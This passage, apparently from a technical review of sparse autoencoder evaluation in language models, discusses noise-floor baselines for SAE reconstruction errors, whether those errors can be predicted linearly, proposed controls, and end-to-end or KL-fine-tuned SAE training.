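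Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, though, because both kinds of difference subtract x to the same extent. Another possibility is that a step toward a real activation replaces x with something the model can process normally, which leads to a definite new prediction, while a step toward a Gaussian vector or a mixture of either kind does not. Whichever explanation is right, mixtures make a better noise floor. A floor built from differences would be too high and make SAEs look better than they should, because much of the damage would come from erasing the current token.

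### The GPT-2 result with the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with both mixtures as well as isotropic noise. The isotropic noise again did far less harm than the SAE errors. The mixtures' mean KL divergence was generally closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, but this varied considerably from layer to layer.

The agreement was best documented at layer 6, where SAE reconstructions and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same mean KL divergence at several values of L0. Sparser SAEs usually make errors with larger norms, so the agreement probably holds over a range of norms. This makes it more convincing than a match at a single norm, where the two curves might happen to cross.

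Lee and Heimersheim chose layer 6 because the SAEs they wanted to compare had been trained there, not because of its result. But it is only one layer, and they state in their abstract that the KL divergence of SAE errors is no longer pathologically high, which could give the impression that the agreement was equally good at every layer.

Lee's forum version lists three possible reasons for the variation between layers: the mixture baseline, the SAEs, or some peculiarity of certain layers in GPT-2 small. The formula for the two floors suggests testing the first by calculating d tr(FΣ)/(tr(F) tr(Σ)) for each layer and comparing it with the observed ratio of the mixture's KL divergence to that of isotropic noise. This is feasible in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues computed F exactly. If the mixture were unusually weak at a layer where the SAE exceeded it, the baseline might be responsible.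 A dominant direction in Σ could cause this weakness.

The comparison also relies on averages. In some individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim looked at, the mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages. They didn't use mixtures to repeat Gurnee's test of 500 random draws at one token, so some reconstructions may still do far more harm than nearly all mixtures of the same length.

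Some later papers overstate the result. Engels and colleagues write that the effect "disappears" when the baseline is the difference between two random activations, which fairly describes layer 6 but not all layers. They also credit Heimersheim and Mendel with this finding, but that work didn't test SAE errors. Giglemiani and colleagues are more careful, and report only that the errors are not pathologically large compared with more realistic baselines.

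### A control that keeps the error's pull toward the mean

Mixtures may instead make an SAE look worse than it should. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, so their errors usually subtract some of the original activation x, although Lee and Heimersheim justify mixtures partly by saying that SAE errors do not necessarily involve x. In the earlier example, an error of length 43.6 had a component of −19 along x. If subtracting x is especially harmful, a mixture of the same length is too mild a comparison.

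Gurnee's length control does not rule out this objection. Shortening x without changing its direction had almost no effect, but this moves x toward the origin, a change that layer normalisation cancels. An SAE that underestimates the strengths of its dictionary directions instead moves x toward the SAE's constant offset, and layer normalisation does not cancel that change.

For example, suppose that an activation x of length 100 is the sum of a mean of length 60 and a perpendicular deviation r of length 80, and that the SAE's error has no component along the mean. The cosine similarity between r and x is 0.8, so if the error has a component of −19 along x, its component along r must be −23.75. This component alone would shorten the deviation from 80 to 56.25 and turn the activation by 10°. Shortening x by 10 units, as in the length control, wouldn't change its direction.

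The dataset mean is a better reference point than the SAE's offset. The average difference direction is x̄ − x, so movement toward the mean is what distinguishes differences from mixtures. Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.42 between real activations measured from the SAE's offset. Measured from the mean, it should be close to zero. Using the offset would therefore treat part of what all activations share as if it were specific to x.

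A control can keep the error's component along r and randomise the rest:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\|x - \bar{x}\|}, \qquad c = e\cdot\hat{r}, \qquad u = \frac{(a-b) - \left((a-b)\cdot\hat{r}\right)\hat{r}}{\left\|(a-b) - \left((a-b)\cdot\hat{r}\right)\hat{r}\right\|}$$

$$x_{\text{control}} = x + c\,\hat{r} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 - c^2}\;u$$

Since u is perpendicular to r, the distance from x is exactly ε. In the example, the control moves the activation 23.75 toward the mean and 36.6 in a random direction that follows the spread of real activations. The equal-cosine baseline at the norm of SAE(x) follows the same principle, but uses the origin in place of the mean and isotropic noise for the random part. To match the reconstruction's length and cosine similarity as well, one can keep the error's component in the plane spanned by x and x̄ and randomise only the component perpendicular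 to it.

The quadratic formula gives an estimate of how much this control would raise the floor. Let D be the KL divergence of a difference divided by that of a mixture of the same length. About half of the difference's squared length lies along r, so the model's sensitivity along r must be 2D − 1 times the average for mixtures. The control has a share c²/ε² of its squared length along r, which gives

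$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{mixture}}} \approx 1 + 2\,\frac{c^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,(D - 1)$$

The share c²/ε² is small for an accurate SAE. If the reconstruction's deviation from the mean has the length that minimizes error, the error is perpendicular to that deviation. Then c = −ε²/|r|, and the share is ε²/|r|², which is roughly the token's fraction of variance unexplained. In the example it is 1,900/6,400, or 30%. If differences did twice as much harm as mixtures (D = 2), the control would raise the floor by a factor of 1.6, and an SAE's KL ratio of 1.5 against mixtures would drop to 0.94. With 10% of the variance unexplained, the floor would rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the ratio would drop to 1.25. The objection therefore matters most for SAEs that have large errors or shrink their reconstructions well below the length that minimizes error.

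These figures are estimates, and there appear to be no published measurements with this control. The control would be most useful at the layers of GPT-2 small where SAE errors still do more harm than mixtures. If it did as much harm as the SAE there, the extra harm would come from the pull toward the mean, and better estimates of the dictionary strengths might remove it. If the SAE still did more harm than the control, the cause would have to be the direction of the rest of the error.

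## Testing whether the errors can be predicted from the input

An SAE's errors can be systematic even when its KL ratio is near 1. An SAE with no direction for the past tense, for example, would make a similar error on every past-tense verb. A simple rule could then predict part of the error from x, even if the error did no more damage than a random mixture.

Engels and colleagues looked for such rules in models newer than GPT-2. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, the researchers dropped the first 200 positions of each text, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and measured R², the share of variance explained, on the rest.

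All three models have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so a regression on pure noise would explain at most about 3% of the variance in the training data, and its R² on the test data would be slightly below zero. Scores well above zero are therefore not the result of overfitting.

### Predicting the length of the error

The first regression predicts one number, the squared error norm, from the activation:

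$$\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 \approx a\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

Predictions from the full activation x explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, with the lowest scores in the first few and last few layers. Engels and colleagues also tried simpler predictors: the token's identity, the number of active dictionary directions, the length of x, and the model's loss. These did much worse, except that token identity beat the full activation in the first few layers.

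A linear function of x can predict the squared length of the error. Suppose the error consists of features missing from the dictionary, all perpendicular to each other and to the rest of x, and each either absent or present with a fixed strength s_i. The squared length of the error is then the sum of s_i² over the missing features that are present. If a is the sum of all the missing directions, each multiplied by its s_i, then a · x equals exactly this sum. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAE reconstructions, whose directions are known. The regression learned a vector a close to the sum of the dictionary directions weighted by their average strengths.

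However, errors in random directions can also pass this test. Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of x almost perfectly from x, so an error with a random direction and 30% of the length of x would get a very high score. Noise built for a noise floor takes its length from the SAE's error on each token, so its length is exactly as predictable as that of the SAE's error. The test shows that some inputs are regularly harder for an SAE than others, but it doesn't measure the direction of the error.

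### Predicting the whole error vector

The second regression predicts every coordinate of the error, using a matrix B with one row and one column per dimension:

$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \approx Bx + \text{constant}$$

Here R² ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE. It was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or a higher L0. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAEs mostly fail to learn large groups of directions.

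Theory gives a reason to expect whole concepts among the errors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives which patterns a dictionary can leave unexplained when it minimizes squared error plus the usual penalty on the sum of strengths. A concept can stay in the errors if, for every dictionary direction, the concept's strength varies widely on tokens where that direction is inactive. A concept such as "labrador", which is present only when "dog" is, can't stay there if the dictionary has a direction for "dog", because tilting that direction toward "labrador" would reduce the loss. The omitted concepts should therefore be fairly independent of the learned ones, which makes them easier for a linear map to pick out. A stronger penalty loosens these constraints. Dorrell's analysis doesn't cover the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested.

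If missing concepts explain the predictable part of the error, an SAE that learns more of the relevant concepts should leave a smaller predictable part. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models. Their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Google DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs, and for the 9B model the remaining error was harder to predict linearly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) relies on similar regularity in the errors. It trains a second SAE on the errors an existing one makes in a particular domain and adds the two outputs.

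### Is the predictable part only shrinkage?

Shrinkage alone could make errors predictable, and Engels and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals. If B only corrected for this, its predictions would have a cosine similarity with x close to 1. The actual value was about 0.5, so uniform shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in the same family of SAEs, but they measured it by γ. In the earlier example, γ was exactly 1 even though the reconstruction was 10% shorter than x, so the two results are compatible.

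If the SAE omitted a group of directions containing a quarter of the squared length of x and reconstructed the rest perfectly, the predicted error would be the omitted part, and its cosine similarity with x would be √0.25 = 0.5. Engels and colleagues suspect this kind of failure.

The check is weaker against a pull toward the mean activation, which would make the error a multiple of x − x̄. The cosine similarity between x − x̄ and x was 0.8 in the earlier example and would be lower if the mean made up more of the activation. It would fall to 0.5 if the mean were about 87% as long as x. Measuring the error's cosine similarity with x − x̄ would show whether such a pull accounts for the result.

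### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression divides each activation into three parts:

$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \underbrace{Bx + \text{constant}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{n(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Engels and colleagues measure the last part by its share of the activations' variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|n(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2} \approx \mathrm{FVU}\times(1 - R^2)$$

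For example, if an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of the error, the nonlinear error is 10% of the total variance. Like the ordinary FVU, the nonlinear FVU can be misleading when one direction dominates the variance. Under Delisle and Tan's formula for splitting the FVU, an SAE that perfectly reconstructs a direction with 97% of the variance could have a nonlinear FVU of 1% while leaving a third of the remaining variance unexplained.

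In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. For example, if a small SAE has an FVU of 25% and an R² of 60%, and a larger one has an FVU of 15% and an R² of 33%, the larger SAE's errors are smaller and less predictable, but the nonlinear FVU is about 10% for both. If this trend continues, even a very large dictionary will not reduce the nonlinear error unless it also uses more directions per token. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

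Engels and colleagues propose that the linear error consists mainly of features the SAE hasn't learned and dense parts of the activation that no sparse dictionary can represent. They attribute the nonlinear error mainly to the SAE itself, for instance to wrong strengths for the directions it did learn. To test the method, they used SAE reconstructions as stand-ins for real activations and passed them through the SAE again, with some directions removed. They then added Gaussian noise either to these activations or to the new reconstructions. The estimate of dense content had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of SAE error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the new reconstructions. The same test failed on sums of random vectors, so the interpretation depends on real features resembling dictionary directions.

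Another result fits this explanation less well. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower, greedy search for the best combination of directions, the total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. A better search should have reduced the nonlinear error if its main source were the encoder's errors in selecting directions, though the greedy search may have missed better combinations.

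The nonlinear error isn't necessarily random, either. A linear map from SAE(x), rather than from x, explained half of its variance. Engels and colleagues caution that this result partly follows from the definition of the nonlinear error, which includes SAE(x) as a term.

They also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, choosing a case where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, and the directions learned from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, and an SAE could still learn a good deal about the nonlinear error. It explained 41% of the variance, whereas by a rough calculation, a dictionary with the original SAE's size and sparsity (about 16,000 directions, 60 active per token)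 could explain only about 15% of isotropic noise in Gemma 2 9B.

### Which tokens are hard, and what each part costs

Larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted most of the variation in a larger SAE's errors by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in size grew. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. These results concern the length of the errors, which doesn't depend on how later layers respond to them. The correlation of KL gaps across layers that Gurnee found, by contrast, could partly reflect predictions that are easy to disturb.

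Engels and colleagues tested how much each part harms the model by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to SAE(x) and measuring how much of the lost cross-entropy this recovered. Both parts recovered roughly as much as their size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. This comparison is a little loose because they measured size by both length and explained variance, and a part with half of the error's variance has 71% of its length. Still, the result gives no sign that either part is especially harmful.

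*ScopeSAE* (2026) divides the error by its relation to the model's prediction rather than by its predictability. It splits the error into a component along the prediction gradient and one perpendicular to it, and adds each back separately. With the paper's own SAE design, reconstructions worked better than the original activations, which *ScopeSAE* attributes to the SAE regularly discarding the perpendicular component. If this is right, an error can be systematic in this sense and still improve the predictions.

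### What random noise would score

The noise baselines provide reference points for both regressions. The scores for noise in this table follow from how each baseline is constructed.

| Perturbation of length ε | R² for its squared length | R² for the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| SAE error in Engels and colleagues | 70–95% | 15–72% |
| Isotropic noise | same as the SAE's | about 0 |
| Either kind of mixture | same as the SAE's | about 0 |
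| Equal cosine, norm of SAE(x) | same as the SAE's | up to 19% in the earlier example |
| Difference a − x | same as the SAE's | up to about 50% |

The values in the last two rows are above zero because these perturbations contain a negative multiple of x or of its deviation from the mean. For the equal-cosine baseline, that component accounts for a fraction of the squared length roughly equal to the FVU if the reconstruction's length minimizes squared error. The shrinkage that squared-error training produces in any imperfect SAE could therefore explain most of an R² of 15%, but not most of an R² of 72% unless the SAE were very poor.

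If an SAE does no more harm than mixtures, a high R² would mean that it regularly loses the same kinds of information, rather than making random errors, and that this loss is about as harmful as a random perturbation of the same length. Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction would then remove part of the error, which would not work for isotropic noise. If R² were 50%, this correction would shorten the error by about 29% on average, though it would not be a sparse sum of interpretable directions.

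These two findings come from different models. Lee and Heimersheim found a ratio near 1 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and Engels and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with newer kinds of SAE. Nobody appears to have published both measurements for the same SAE.

### A control with errors from other tokens

Predictability doesn't tell us whether the match between an error and its token affects the damage. The control suggested earlier, with rescaled errors from other tokens, would test this. If e_j is the error from a token in another text, this shuffled-error control substitutes

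$$x_{\text{shuffled}} = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{e_j}{\|e_j\|}$$

Unlike Gaussian noise with the errors' covariance, the control keeps any further structure in their directions. Its vector R² would be about zero. For small perturbations, the quadratic approximation shows what the comparison measures. Let u be the direction of a token's own error, F the model's sensitivity matrix at that token, and C the average of uuᵀ over all tokens:

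$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{SAE}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^2\,u^\top F u\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{shuffled}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(FC)\right]$$

The two can differ only if the error's direction is related to the sensitivity or the error norm at the same token. Comparing both with a mixture distinguishes several cases, shown here with invented KL divergences.

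| SAE | Shuffled errors | Mixture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | The SAE errs in directions to which the model is sensitive on most tokens |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The errors are harmful only at their own tokens |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither the directions nor the match adds harm |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | The directions are harmful in general, but the errors do less damage at their own tokens |

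The last two cases have the same KL ratio of 1 against mixtures, and only the shuffled errors tell them apart.

This control appears to have no published uses. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a related test that shuffles the dictionary, keeping the number and values of the active strengths but assigning them to different directions. Shuffling greatly increased the loss in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The test can't serve as a noise floor because it doesn't hold the reconstruction's distance from x fixed.

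The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports the closest experiment with errors. It used Gemma 2 2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Inserting the error from a matching sentence with a singular subject shifted the prediction toward the singular verb, so the errors carried information about the subject. A reader asked in the comments whether the linear or the nonlinear error was responsible, which the experiments had not tested. The post's errors come from nearly identical sentences and keep their original length, whereas the control requires errors from unrelated texts, rescaled to ε.

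Several details would affect the result of the control:

- **Pull toward the mean.** A borrowed error subtracts part of another activation instead of part of x, which could make the control too mild. As with mixtures, one can keep the original error's component along x − x̄ and replace only the rest.
- **Missing features.** If an SAE omits a feature, its error subtracts that feature, which is probably absent already on another token. Repeating the test with −e_j would show whether the sign matters.
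- **Several positions at once.** Choosing a new source for every position also destroys any correlation between the errors within a text. One can replace a single token, or borrow a whole sequence of errors from another text and keep their order.
- **The choice of source tokens.** Rescaling a tiny error to a large ε could amplify an unusual direction, so the source should have a similar error norm. Using the same token in a different context would show how much of the harm depends on the context and how much on the token alone.

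## Autoencoders trained to reduce the downstream effect

The SAEs compared with noise so far were trained only on activations, so KL divergence was an independent test. Some other methods run the rest of the language model during training and penalise the SAE for changing the model's predictions, so KL divergence is no longer an independent test. An SAE trained this way can have a low KL ratio even though its reconstructions are far from x.

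### End-to-end training

Because squared error takes no account of what the model uses, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction term. During training they replace x with SAE(x) at one layer, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

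Here y and ŷ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the substitution, and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The formula puts the altered probabilities first, but for small changes the order makes little difference. The loss doesn't include the distance between x and SAE(x), so it doesn't penalize a reconstruction for differing from x as long as the predictions stay the same.

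This freedom has a risk, which Braun and colleagues point out. The later layers might arrive at the same predictions by a different computation, for instance one that uses a transformation the model normally reserves for something else. Their second variant adds a penalty for changing the later activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\left\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\right\|^2$$

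The SAE sits at layer l of L, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer k, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation there after the substitution. The sum leaves out layer l, so the SAE can still discard anything that doesn't affect the later layers.

Braun and colleagues trained both variants and ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They chose three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts:

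| SAE | L0 | Increase in cross-entropy | Mean length relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

Both end-to-end variants needed about half as many active directions as ordinary SAEs, or fewer, for the same increase in loss. At equal L0, their increase in loss was less than 45% of that from ordinary SAEs. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much text did not noticeably narrow the gap.

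### Very short reconstructions raise the noise floor

The last column of the table, which leaves out the first position of each text, matters most for a comparison with noise. Two vectors can't be closer together than the difference between their lengths, so the error norm must average at least 69% of the length of x for the end-to-end SAE, 44% for the variant that matches later layers, and only 8% for the ordinary SAE.

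Braun and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to layer normalisation, which largely cancels changes in length. The remaining effect of length is no longer negligible for vectors this short. In the earlier example, the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, which would turn an activation of length 31 by 44°, compared with 17° for one of length 100.

Equal-distance noise is a misleading baseline for such an SAE. Suppose x has length 100 and the reconstruction has length 31 and is turned by 25.8°, the angle in the earlier example. The error norm is then 73.4, and noise of that length turns x by about 36°. The SAE could have a smaller downstream effect than this noise because most of its error is a change of length, which the next layer largely cancels. The equal-cosine vector with the norm of SAE(x) removes this advantage, and its random direction can come from a real-activation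 mixture instead of isotropic noise.

Shrinkage explains only part of the difference. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end reconstructions improved greatly but were still worse than the ordinary ones. This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary SAE, because it had two and a half times as many active directions as the end-to-end one.

### Extending the error beyond the reconstruction

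At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of ordinary SAEs and both kinds of end-to-end SAE, up to a length of 101. The KL curves of ordinary SAEs tracked those of covariance-matched mixtures, while those of both end-to-end kinds stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply.

The low part of the curve is what the training should produce. It pushes down the KL divergence at SAE(x), which is one point on the line, and puts no constraint on points beyond it. Shrinkage could explain much of the steep part too. If an error points mostly back toward the origin, following it first shortens the activation, which changes its direction very little. Close to the origin, the direction swings round quickly. The table shows this for the two reconstructions of an activation of length 100, both turned by 25.8°:

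| Distance moved along the error | Angle to x, reconstruction of length 90 | Angle to x, reconstruction of length 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11° | 3° |
| 40 | 24° | 7° |
| 60 | 36° | 15° |
| 80 | 48° | 35° |
| 100 | 58° | 85° |

The second error direction is nearly harmless at first and very harmful later, even if the model is no less sensitive to the component perpendicular to x. To separate this effect from real differences in sensitivity, one could rotate x toward SAE(x) while keeping its length fixed. If the curve for end-to-end SAEs still stayed low and then rose steeply, shrinkage would not be the cause.

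Lee and Heimersheim also found that the effect of L0 on the end-to-end curves reverses between short and long perturbations. According to Daniel Lee's forum version, the reversal disappears for the purely end-to-end SAEs when one measures the distance between final-layer activations instead. This suggests that training on KL divergence shaped the curves, and Lee suspects that the training objective causes the reversal.

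### Unused information or a different route

An end-to-end SAE can achieve a low KL divergence by leaving out information that the model doesn't use, which is the purpose of the method, or by producing unnatural activations that happen to lead to the right predictions. In the forum version, Lee suspects the second, and suggests that these SAEs exploit the space outside the region where activations normally lie.

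The suspicion comes from a test in which Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along SAE dictionary directions that were inactive in the current text, using SAEs with an L0 of about 30. The directions of the purely end-to-end SAE had the least effect, although one would expect an SAE trained on the model's output to find the most influential directions. They suggest that these directions are more isotropic, and perturbations in isotropic directions take longer to leave the activation plateau. They base this on Braun and colleagues' finding that the end-to-end directions were less tightly clustered than those of ordinary SAEs.

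Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the length of a random perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and that its effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. End-to-end training can use these differences by moving an SAE's error into directions to which the loss is insensitive.

Two results from Braun and colleagues support the suspicion for the purely end-to-end SAE. It changed the activations in later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did, although both raised the loss equally. Retraining it from a different random start also produced quite different dictionary directions, so many dictionaries can yield the same predictions, and at most a few of them could match the features the model uses.

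The same tests count against the suspicion for the variant trained to match later layers' activations. Its later-layer activations were about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's, and training from different random starts gave similar directions. Lee and Heimersheim say it is unclear how far the problem affects this variant. Its KL curve also stays low and then rises steeply, but an SAE could produce that shape either by leaving out unused information or by reaching the output through different computations.

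Braun and colleagues give a clear case of information that the model barely uses. At layer 10, the SAE they trained to match later layers' activations reconstructed the direction of greatest variance poorly at every position after the first (the correlation with the original was 0.262). This error probably has little effect on the output, because replacing the activation's component along that direction with the one from another text gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, the lowest among the top 30 principal directions. The ordinary SAE reconstructed the direction faithfully, but its dictionary was more complex, with a cluster of hundreds of dictionary directions pointing partly away from that direction.

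Braun and colleagues also consider Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They reply that an explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good defence of the training method, but it doesn't make the KL ratio independent evidence about the dictionary. That evidence has to come from measures outside the loss, such as agreement between random starts.

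### Adding a KL term at the end of training

Most of the gain doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added a KL term for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss in this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

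The factor α is recomputed for each batch to make the two terms equally large. It is treated as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out. Without α, one would have to tune the balance by hand, because the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer.

Karvonen's main result is that fine-tuning cut the increase in cross-entropy loss by 20 to 50% on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, fine-tuning matched or beat training with both loss terms for the whole run when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 active directions, and took about half the time. It did worse with 20 active directions, where it had not yet converged.

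Unlike the loss of Braun and colleagues, Karvonen's includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as combining the two terms, but a significantly higher squared error. Keeping the squared-error term therefore has little effect on validation loss and makes the comparison with noise easier to interpret. If the error norm barely changes while the KL divergence falls, the noise floor stays about the same, and the KL ratio falls because errors of a given size do less harm to the model's predictions.

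Much of the harm that fine-tuning removes seems to have a simple cause. A rank-2 correction, which can change a weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Small linear or nonlinear corrections to the SAE's output achieved about 60% of it, but added almost nothing after fine-tuning. Karvonen concludes that these methods mostly fix the same easily corrected error. This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear map can predict part of the error, though nobody has shown that the predictable part overlaps with the easily corrected part. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that this kind of fine-tuning can also improve transcoders, which are similar networks that predict the output of part of a layer from its input.

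The effect on interpretability is less clear. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench suite for 15 million tokens and tested them again:

| SAE | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK, fine-tuned | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

Sparse probing tests whether single dictionary directions can detect known concepts. RAVEL tests whether one fact about something, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing others. SCR and TPP test whether removing selected directions affects only the intended concept. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs. In a separate comparison, SAEs trained with the KL term throughout scored notably lower on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and one other test, despite similar cross-entropy.

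Some of these differences may be meaningless. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that SCR and TPP fail several reliability checks and recommends against using them. It also found that the other SAEBench scores are noisier than researchers assume. Without SCR and TPP, the results favor fine-tuning for ReLU SAEs and count slightly against it for TopK SAEs. Karvonen notes that the benchmarks reward neatly separated concepts, whereas the model's own representations may be more entangled.

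### Lower cross-entropy with higher KL divergence

The two measures of damage usually rise and fall together, but they moved in opposite directions in *ScopeSAE*. Its SAE doesn't work at a fixed layer. For each token, it uses the layer at which the activation contributes most to the prediction, as estimated from the gradient. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active directions, the results were:

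| SAE | Change in cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| TopK at a fixed layer | +0.10 | 109 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder fine-tuned with a KL term | +0.07 | 98 |

The KL figures are probably sums over 512-token sequences, because the paper's training code adds up the divergence over each sequence. That would make them about 0.97, 0.21 and 0.19 per token.

To see how this can happen, let r be the true probabilities of the next token, p the model's original predictions and q its predictions after the substitution. The expected change in cross-entropy is

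$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{KL}(r, q) - \mathrm{KL}(r, p)$$

If r equals p, the increase in cross-entropy is KL(p, q), as in the earlier three-token example, and can't be negative. If the model is imperfect, a substitution can improve its predictions while making the reconstruction less faithful to the model. Suppose a word comes next 80% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.5. A substitution that raises this probability to 0.7 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.17, but the KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.09.

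The method uses the actual next token to choose the layer. *ScopeSAE* rules this out as the cause of the reduction in loss, because using the model's own top prediction instead gave nearly the same reduction (0.206).

The paper's explanation is that the SAE discards components perpendicular to the prediction gradient. The SAE's error is less aligned with the prediction gradient than a random vector would be (a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.010, against 0.018 by chance). But restoring only the component perpendicular to the gradient raised the cross-entropy by 0.33. For a very small error, this component would have no effect on the loss, so the error must be too large for the gradient to approximate its effect. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't settle the cause either, because training the altered predictions to match the original ones should remove most of the improvement, whatever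 produced it.

A noise comparison based only on cross-entropy would give ScopeSAE a negative ratio wherever noise raises the loss, and would not measure how much the predictions had changed.

### Equal errors that damage different abilities

Average KL divergence can also miss damage to a particular ability. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs to preserve what simple linear predictors can read from the activations. For a batch of activations X, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) turns any list of target values y into predictions K_X y, where

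$$K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top$$

Here n is the number of activations and λ is the strength of the penalty. The training loss combines squared error with the difference between the predictions from X and those from its reconstruction. The squared error is necessary because rotating all the activations together would leave every such prediction unchanged but give the language model's later layers the wrong inputs.

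Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, with the extra term used for one SAE in each pair. Within each pair, the squared errors differed by at most 0.31%. The SAE with the extra term distorted the linear predictions 10.6 to 11.4% less than the one without it, and its average KL divergence on ordinary text was 0.9 to 2.6% lower.

The model nevertheless did worse with the new SAEs on a standard test of whether it can work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The original model was right 99.66% of the time. Accuracy with the new SAEs was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with their ordinary partners. Since the error norms are nearly equal within each pair, the noise floors should be too, and the KL ratio would be slightly better for the SAE that harms this ability more.

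### What a KL ratio below 1 means

An SAE can have a KL ratio below 1 because its error is small in the directions that matter, or because the error contains a large component that has no effect. Suppose the noise floor grows with the square of the error norm, as it does for small perturbations:

| SAE | Error norm | KL of the SAE | Noise floor | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
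| B | 40 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| C | 20 | 0.0125 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

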